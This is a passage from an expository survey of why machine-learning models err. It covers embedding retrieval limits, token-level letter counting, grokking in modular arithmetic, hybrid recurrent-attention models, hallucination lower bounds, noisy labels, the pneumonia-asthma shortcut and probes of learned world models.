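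These low scores do not show that the vectors were too short. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, they could fit the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, whereas the models that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 collections, including LIMIT. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and calculated a vector for each query that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all the collections, these vectors found more than 95 per cent of the relevant documents, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. Query vectors from trained models rarely found more than half.

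Training on example queries helped only with those queries. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but found 6.8 per cent of the relevant documents for new ones, although training had covered every relevant document. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, it scored 98 per cent on training queries and 25 per cent on new ones.

Most of these failures therefore look like acquisition errors. Some doubt remains because Wikum and colleagues calculated each ideal vector from the known answer, which proves that a good vector exists for every query but not that one network of practical size could compute all of them from the text. They also prove that good vectors can be hard to learn even when a small network could compute them. In their artificial task, each part of the answer depends on whether the number of certain keywords in the query is odd or even,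 so changing one word can change the result completely. Any method that learns from averages over the training data, as common forms of gradient descent do, needs exponentially many such averages to beat random guessing.

Another option is to store one vector for each token of a document. For each vector in the query, the program finds the best match in the document, then adds up the scores. On LIMIT, a model of this type, GTE-ModernColBERT, found 99.8 per cent of the relevant documents for new queries after training. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, describe a family of search tasks in which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank the documents correctly, while sets of vectors grow only polynomially. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) finds that single vectors can approximate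 multi-vector scores on any bounded, finite collection, but may need far more dimensions.

### Counting letters through tokens

Tokens make some easy questions difficult for language models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, each represented by a number that does not encode its spelling.

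This encoding preserves the information about letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, observes that the number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens, here 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store each token's letter counts and add them up. The spam filter's encoding, by contrast, permanently loses word order.

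DeepSeek-R1 answers the question correctly. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. R1 spells the word out, checks each letter and arrives at one D. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two share an architecture and a set of tokens. Spelling the word out adds no information, just as the product x₁x₂ added none in the exclusive-or example, but it turns the letters into separate tokens that the model can count. V3's mistake is a representation error in the sense that its tokens represent letters poorly, and DeepSeek overcame it through training without changing the tokens.

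*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how tokens affect eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. Without reasoning steps, the models were right for 97.7 per cent of English words that form a single token and for 46.2 per cent of those that take six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100 and 75 per cent.

Words with more tokens also tend to have more letters, so this decline does not prove that tokens are responsible. A comparison with random strings of the same lengths is better evidence. Tokenisers split random strings into smaller pieces, with about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so each token hides less spelling. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the main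 difficulty, the models should have done better on English.

Older small models are poor at these tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families counted letters with accuracy little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and that the Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1". Newer and larger models do much better. In Larni and colleagues' tests with four worked examples, Qwen3.5 gave the right string length 70 per cent of the time with 2 billion parameters and 96 per cent with 27 billion. Models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90 per cent or more at finding string lengths, detecting a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. The strongest commercial systems are much larger and were not among the eight models tested, but they probably do at least as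 well, since accuracy on string length rose with both size and reasoning.

Reasoning does not always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95 per cent of the time without it and 89 per cent with it. Long texts also remain difficult. When Larni and colleagues gave the models a document of a few hundred words and asked for the text between two numbered character positions, the best model was exactly right only 6.75 per cent of the time. Finding the 1,500th character by spelling out the text could take 1,500 steps, compared with a few for a single word.

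### Thirty-nine arithmetic tasks

The networks involved in search and letter counting have model families that nobody can describe exactly. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built a network simple enough to describe exactly and checked whether it failed where the mathematics predicted. In each of their 39 tasks, the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 96 and must compute the remainder of some expression after division by 97. In 35 tasks the expression is ma + nb, where m and n are small whole numbers. The other four expressions are ab, a² + b, a + b² and a² + b².

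The network receives each number as a point on a circle. The number a becomes x₁ = ω^a and b becomes x₂ = ω^b, where ω = e^(2πi/97) stands for one 97th of a full turn. Multiplying two points therefore adds the numbers they stand for. Each hidden unit j raises a weighted sum of the inputs to a fixed power k, and the output is

y = Σ_j v_j (w₁_j x₁ + w₂_j x₂)^k.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only terms of the form x₁^l x₂^(k−l), where l runs from 0 to k. Each term equals ω^(la + (k−l)b). Adding hidden units changes the coefficients of these terms but never adds a new term. The network can therefore represent ma + nb only if m + n = k. With k = 2, it can learn 2a, a + b and 2b, but not a + 2b, which would need the term x₁x₂².

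Kam and colleagues trained the network 585 times, using five values of k, from 2 to 6, and three random starting points per task. All 510 runs that the mathematics predicted would fail did fail. In those runs, the network could not even memorise its training examples, scoring about 1 per cent on them, which is the level of chance. Of the 75 runs predicted to succeed, 74 did, and the other succeeded when they repeated it with more training.

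They then gave the same tasks to a standard two-layer network with a separate input for each number. It memorised the training examples in every task. The restricted network had failed at every k on the four tasks without the form ma + nb. On those tasks, the standard network typically answered new examples correctly, but only 3,700 to 7,500 training steps after memorising the training examples. Researchers call this delay grokking. Some of the standard network's other runs had generalised only partly when training ended after 8,000 steps.

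Kam and colleagues then let training choose the point for each number instead of fixing the points in advance. The restricted network learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every value of k, which shows that the fixed encoding had caused its earlier failures on those tasks. For a² + b, for example, training can represent a by ω^(a²), so the encoding does the squaring. The network still failed on ab because of its architecture. With any encoding, its output is a sum of k + 1 terms, each a function of a multiplied by a function of b. A 97-by-97 table of such outputs has a rank of at most k + 1, which means that k + 1 basic patterns are enough to build all its rows, but the table for ab has rank 97.

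The restricted network is artificial, but a standard network can fail in the same way if one of its layers is too narrow. Kam and colleagues made a standard network pass its input through a layer of only d numbers and trained it to add a and b. With d at 1 or 2, it could not fit its training examples. With d at 4 or 8, it memorised them but had not generalised after 50,000 steps. With d at 16 or more, it generalised, and the delay fell from about 15,000 steps to about 5,000 as d grew.

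### Does a more expressive architecture pay at scale?

The limits of large language models built on the transformer are less obvious because the transformer can already do so much. It applies a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and each layer processes all positions at once. This makes training fast but limits the model on tasks in which every step depends on the one before. For example, a program might assign values to five variables and then swap pairs of them many times. To know what one variable holds at the end, a reader has to follow the swaps in order. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that no transformer of fixed depth can do this in a single pass for programs of every length, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

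The result applies only to a single pass. A transformer that outputs the variables after each swap can use that output in later passes, much as R1 uses the letters it has spelled out. Boman summarises proofs that such intermediate output extends what a transformer can express, and that the size of the gain depends on how much output is allowed.

A recurrent network reads the input in order and updates a fixed-size memory, so it can follow the swaps without notes. Merrill and colleagues used a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies its memory by a matrix at each step. In their version, the matrix can come close to I − 2kkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged and k is a vector of length 1. If k is (1, −1)/√2, then I − 2kkᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying by it swaps two stored values. Without the factor of 2, both rows become (½, ½), and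 the multiplication replaces both values with their average.

A recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot hold every entry of a very long list, whereas attention can look back and find a particular entry. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid with both kinds of layer can do a task that neither kind can do alone. The task is to run a program that stores a long list of zeros and ones, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables repeatedly and then looks up the entry at one of those positions. The recurrent layers track the swaps, and an attention layer finds the entry. In tests with small trained models, the hybrid's accuracy stayed almost perfect as the programs grew, while that of the transformer and the recurrent network declined. A hybrid without the factor of 2 scored 57 per cent with 128 swaps, not much better than chance.

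To test the idea at scale, they trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It closely resembles an earlier transformer, Olmo 3 7B, except that three quarters of its layers are recurrent. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On a test using documents of about 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 per cent and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 per cent when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. With a newer method, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 per cent.

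The gains were less consistent on code, which was the motivating example. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1 and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After a second stage on selected data, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1.

Merrill and colleagues also trained sets of smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data. From the results, they estimate that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and about 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The estimate for 70 billion is an extrapolation well beyond the sizes they tested. With computation fixed at 10²² arithmetic operations, they predict a slightly lower loss for the hybrid, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

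They suggest that greater expressiveness helps because predicting text involves many small tasks. If an architecture can express a task, it may learn a compact solution from a few examples. Otherwise it has to approximate the task with something like a large lookup table, which takes more data. On this account, an architecture that can express more tasks should learn more from the same text, even on tests unrelated to swapping variables.

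Merrill and colleagues' comparisons of different designs give mixed support to the explanation that hybrids do better because they are more expressive. Hybrids built with Mamba2, a recurrent layer that cannot follow swaps in this way, improved less with scale, as the explanation predicts. But hybrids built with Gated DeltaNet improved about as much without the factor of 2 as with it, even though those without it did much worse on the swapping tests. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Gated DeltaNet may help for another reason, such as more stable training, or the version without the factor of 2 may be able to express more than anyone has yet proved. The evidence for the hybrid design is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressiveness explains its advantage.

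## Errors that come from the data and the training

A model whose architecture can express the right function still has to acquire it. Acquisition can fail because the training data lacks a fact or contains a false one, because an easier pattern fits the data just as well, or because training never finds weights that work.

### Facts the data does not cover

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

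This probably happens because the training text seldom or never gave the date. The network has enough room to store it. Choosing one date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, or two to three parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters. Linking the date to a name takes more, but the model evidently does this for famous people.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors of this kind. Each prompt in their setting asks for one fact, such as a person's birthday. The right answer is random and independent of the answers to other prompts, so no pattern helps to predict it. The training data consists of N examples, each of which gives either the right answer or "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each fact. A singleton is a prompt that the data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.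 With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training algorithm then produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the model's error rate on prompts that arrive with the same frequencies as in training, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt allows, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the limit is

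0.2000 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 ≈ 0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18.

The model therefore gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error here is at most about 20 per cent, so the lower limit is nearly exact. The lower limit is much weaker for smaller samples. It falls to about 8 per cent with a million examples and below zero with 10,000, where it places no constraint on the error.

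An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing says that the share of singletons in a sample, or things seen only once, is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about a fifth of further statements will concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all. The data does not favour any of the 365 dates for these people. Unlike the trigram bound, which came from the model family, this bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not help. More data helps, and so does a database that the model can consult.

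A model can avoid the limit by declining to answer. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all responses it rates above 1/E and how often those responses occur in the language it was built to imitate. A model that always answers "I don't know" about people it has no data on, although writers who mention those people do give dates, makes no errors but is badly calibrated, because it is certain of a response that seldom occurs. δ then rises to about 0.20, and the limit falls below zero.

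The first stage of training, which produces a base model, works against this solution. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all those responses by a common factor would improve the model's fit to the text, so training that reaches a minimum of the loss leaves δ close to zero. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. Later training can reward the model for declining to answer, but developers also want high test scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right.

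The theorem fits birthdays better than many other facts, which are partly predictable. A model can get those right without having seen them, for example by guessing a person's native language from their country.

### False content

The singleton theorem assumes that every training statement is true. Real training text contains mistakes, and a well-calibrated base model repeats them about as often as writers make them. If a tenth of the statements on some question repeat a misconception, about a tenth of the model's answers will too. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which language models reproduced errors from their training data, and note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as conspiracy theories.

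Given enough examples, a classifier can learn the true rule despite random labelling errors, but it can learn the wrong rule from systematic ones. If each label in a spam collection has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, about nine in ten copies of the same email still carry the right label, so the true rule remains the best predictor of the recorded labels. If an annotator marks every newsletter as spam, a rule that treats all newsletters as spam fits the recorded labels better than the true rule, and more labels from the same annotator only reinforce it.

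Even random errors in the labels can make some tasks much harder to learn. One example is a parity task in which the label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a string are ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which bits count. Each correctly labelled example gives an equation, and for a string of 25 bits, 25 independent equations identify the bits that count. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the probability that all 25 equations are right is only 0.9^25, or about 7 per cent. For 100 bits, it is about 1 in 38,000. Nobody knows an efficient method for long strings with noisy labels.

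In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and plain networks of fully connected layers on this task with controlled shares of wrong labels, then tested them against correct labels. The transformers coped better with the wrong labels and were less prone to overfitting. But they had trouble with parities over many bits, even when these predicted the label well, whereas the plain networks kept improving with more data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. Paren also trained the transformer, but not the plain network, with dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorising.

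Wrong labels do not change what a network can compute. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a task where the label was the parity of 12 of the 25 input bits, and flipped 10 per cent of the labels. A two-layer network trained directly on the task failed. When they added hints to the inputs, giving the parity of the first few relevant bits, and gradually withdrew them during training, the network learned to compute the parity from the 25 bits alone, even though the labels were just as noisy.

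### Shortcuts

A model can learn a harmful rule from accurate data. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was present in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had lowered their death rate.

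The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The project still chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change. The networks had presumably learned the same rule, and nobody could tell what other dangerous rules they contained.

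Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model that people can still read to records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. An editor can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and the result still belongs to the same model family. The family could therefore represent the correct relationship, but training produced a function that fitted the records better. An ordinary test would not have exposed the mistake, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same kind of care. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

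The curves also showed a problem with the heart rate data. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, because the records used 0 for any rate that was normal or unmeasured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no basis for a prediction if someone entered a healthy pulse of 70.

Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. Statements about countries, for instance, linked two names with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The wording was deliberately vague so that the pattern, not the meaning, indicated the type of fact. They then put the same names into a pattern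 that belonged to another subject, such as musical or literary genres.

| Model size | Trained pattern | Paraphrase | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

The paraphrases keep the meaning but change the structure, so the drop in score on them indicates the effect of unfamiliar wording alone. The largest model's score fell by 10 percentage points on paraphrases and by 54 on patterns from another subject. That gap is good evidence that the model had linked grammar to subject. The evidence is weaker for the smallest model, whose score fell by 40 points on paraphrases and 51 on patterns from another subject. The largest model also scored 93 per cent when antonyms replaced key words in the trained pattern, even though they changed the statement's meaning.

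The models had stored most of the facts, since they completed them correctly when they were phrased in the pattern used in training. Ordinary text seldom links grammar to topic so closely, so drops this large are probably unusual in everyday use.

Changing one attribute while keeping the rest the same is harder with images than with sentences. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator that redraws a patient's X-ray as it might look if, for example, the patient were older or had a medical device. They used such images to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

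### Functions that training does not find

A transformer can also fail when the data is complete, correct and free of shortcuts. The standard example is computing the parity of a whole string, which depends on every bit. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer can do this for strings of every length, but two layers are enough. Earlier constructions relied on impractical features, such as position codes that depend on the length of the string. The paper's four-layer construction avoids these and has far fewer layers than a typical language model.

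In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why these solutions are hard to find through training. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, it grows only as √n, since most strings are not close to a tie. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

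An attention layer computes weighted averages of its inputs. In a string of 1,000 bits, changing the number of ones from 500 to 501 flips the parity but moves a plain average only from 0.500 to 0.501. To compute parity, the network therefore has to magnify tiny differences. It can do this with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides a set of activations by their spread and so enlarges differences when the spread is small. Either method also magnifies small errors in the weights.

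To make this precise, Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights θ move a short distance Δ in a random direction:

L = E_x E_Δ (T_θ+Δ(x) − T_θ(x))².

For a wide transformer whose outputs are +1 and −1, moving the weights even a very short distance provably produces an average squared error, L, of at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length, n, when strings are very long. This ratio tends to zero for majority but is 1 for parity. An average squared error of 1 is no better than that of a model that outputs 0 whatever the input. Even a tiny change to the weights can therefore ruin a parity solution if the string is long enough.

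The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, and the loss rises steeply around them. Training starts from random weights, which usually give functions of low sensitivity, and tends to settle in flatter regions. The theorem also shows that small errors in the weights matter more as the string grows, which explains why a transformer that handles short strings often fails on longer ones.

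Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and the other simple functions they tested, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At 25 bits, the loss on parity fell suddenly during training, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. These measurements cover only successful runs, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the others. The theorem describes the loss landscape for very long strings, but not the path that training takes through it.

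Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. A model can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next bit. With this method, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to multiplication and finding a median, whose sensitivity also grows in proportion to length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error for new strings, assuming an idealised learner that prefers flat solutions. For parity, this limit grows exponentially with length if the model answers in one step, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. A large upper limit does not prove that the one-step error is large.

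Parity over a hidden subset of bits is hard to learn for a different reason, which is not specific to transformers. Suppose the parity depends on bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess is wrong whenever bits 3 and 4 differ, which is half the time, so it scores no better than a coin flip. An almost correct guess therefore gives the learner no sign that it is close, and if the subset contains 12 of 25 bits, there are 5.2 million possibilities. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that ordinary networks with width proportional to the number of bits can represent every such parity, but that gradient descent cannot learn all of them in a polynomial number of steps.

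Transformers can also benefit from hints like those that helped the two-layer network. Tsilivis and colleagues gave transformers up to 25 numbers and asked for the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number. Models trained only on final answers failed, while those trained to write out each running total succeeded. When training then removed the written totals one by one, it often produced a model that gave the final answer directly and was right on more than 95 per cent of new examples. The network could therefore represent the one-step solution, but direct training had failed to find it. However, on inputs whose sums were skewed in one direction, the models that answered directly did well much less often than those that wrote out their steps.

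Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that this kind of training works for hidden parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because the simplified model, unlike standard transformers, has a built-in function that alternates between 0 and 1 as a sum increases.

More data can supply missing facts, but it can also make a failed search worse. Paren trained a transformer for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples, and one twice as wide for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples. The larger model did worse. At 256 examples a step, the first model saw each example about 320 times and the second about 21 times. With large data sets, accuracy was low even on the training examples, so training ended before the models could fit the data. Increasing the number of steps along with the data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

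Even with written steps, a transformer cannot learn everything it can express. With hand-set weights and unlimited written steps, it can carry out any computation. But *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under standard assumptions about the transformer's design, the functions it can learn from short inputs and extend to longer ones remain within TC⁰, the same class that limits a transformer in a single pass. Parity is in TC⁰, so this result does not rule out learning it.

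### Was the asthma error a missing feature?

The pneumonia case looks like an acquisition error because the model family contained a function with the right sign for asthma. It can also be described as a representation error, of the type Meek calls feature-blindness, because the 46 features in the records covered history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray but not treatment. If two asthma patients have identical records, and one goes to intensive care and survives while the other goes home and dies, the model has to give both the same risk. Under this description, the remedy is to record the care each patient received.

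Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of 100 asthma patients receive intensive care and five of them die, while two of the five who do not receive it die. Without a feature for intensive care, the model would learn a 7 per cent risk of death for asthma patients, which is below the 11 per cent death rate among all patients in the records. With the feature, it could separate a risk of about 5 per cent with intensive care from one of 40 per cent without it, although the second figure is based on only five patients. If all 100 had received intensive care, adding the feature would replace the representation error with a gap in coverage, because the records would contain no asthma patient without such care. The model could then estimate their risk without it only by assuming that intensive care helps them as much as it helps other patients.

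The data may be missing more than treatment. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, people with asthma probably also pay closer attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A model that included intensive care but not how soon patients sought help could still underestimate the risk for people with asthma.

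The other description concerns the labels. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know whether a patient would die without admission, but its records show only whether the patient died after whatever care the hospital gave. If intensive care saved a patient, "survived" is the wrong answer to the hospital's question, so this is an acquisition error. The direct remedy is to collect outcomes for untreated asthma patients, but Caruana (2017) points out in a set of slides that this would be unethical.

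Caruana and colleagues list several repairs that need no new patients. Developers could relabel every asthma patient as a death, but that would confuse needing care with dying. They could leave asthma patients out of the training data, but then the model would have no evidence about them. They could delete the asthma feature, although the model might recover part of the pattern from records of wheezing or chronic lung disease. Or doctors could redraw the asthma term by hand, supplying the missing knowledge as in expert systems, but they would have to choose how much asthma raises the risk without data to check their choice.

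The two descriptions agree on what happened to the patients but differ on what the model is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, the labels are right and a feature is missing, but if it is meant to predict deaths without admission, many of the labels are wrong. A hospital that only wanted to forecast deaths under its current practice could use the asthma rule as it stands, because the rule is correct for that purpose.

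For admission decisions, recording the care each patient received is still a sensible first step, because it would show how many asthma patients went without intensive care. If enough did, and they were otherwise similar to the rest, the model could estimate the risk from their outcomes. If almost none did, the hospital would have to rely on its doctors' judgement.

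## Models that predict well from a poor internal representation

The asthma rule gave wrong answers to the hospital's question. A model can also answer every test question correctly and still have an internal structure that fails when someone trains it for a related task. In that case, training has produced a representation error that test scores do not reveal, because the outputs are right.

Johannes Kepler's account of the planets is a comparable case. In the seventeenth century he found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that could also be used to solve problems Kepler's geometry could not.

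### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the physics behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering a range of 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions.

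The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

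F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer, which means that they trained it briefly on a new task, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

They repeated the exercise for the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

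Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, so getting five formulas does not necessarily mean that the network had learned five laws. It is safer to conclude that its predictions followed no simple law.

The task is also difficult because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions do not reveal the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two known forces from each test orbit to the training data, which left distance as the only quantity that changed within an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. Its predictions still implied an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

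### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the physics, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner with few examples has to rely on its inductive bias to generalise beyond them. If a network has organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, it should use those quantities to generalise in any new task that depends on them.

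The tester begins by specifying a world model, which consists of a set of states and a function φ that gives the state for each input. The tester then invents many small datasets D in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each, and compares the predictions m_D for new inputs. When there are finitely many states and each label is 0 or 1, the probe gives two scores:

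R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network treats equal states alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats different states differently.

Suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each input is a list of moves. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. For each dataset, the tester labels each square 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. A network that tracks the square will give the first two lists the same label in every dataset, and will give "right, right" a different label in about half of them. A network that uses only the last move will always give "right" and "right, right" the same label, which lowers D-IB. It will sometimes give "right" and "right, right, left" different labels, which lowers R-IB. A network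 that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so the probe needs both scores.

With random labels, even a perfect network gives two different squares the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits they used a version of the probe that measures how similar two predictions are. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets whose labels were weighted sums of the quantities in Newton's description, and compared it with a learner that received those quantities directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

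### Squares in a row and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues used the row of squares as one of their tests and called it a lattice. They also used Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. In Othello, the input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the resulting board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each setting. The top prediction was always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The table gives the probe scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

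| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The lattice scores are for five squares. The networks did better with fewer squares, and the transformer was consistently the weakest of the five kinds of network. In Othello, training on 20 million games left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

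Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states that allow the same next moves. Squares 2, 3 and 4 of the row all allow a move in either direction, so a network can identify the legal moves by tracking only whether the counter is at an end. The scores support this explanation. For pairs of different Othello boards, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

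Another of their results makes the Othello finding less clear-cut. They fine-tuned the networks to judge which colour had more pieces, which depends on the whole board. The transformer trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. Training on games had therefore taught it something useful about the board, although its probe scores had not improved. Across the five kinds of network, probe scores correlated positively with results on three tasks of this kind, at about 0.46 to 0.97, but five is a small sample for a correlation.

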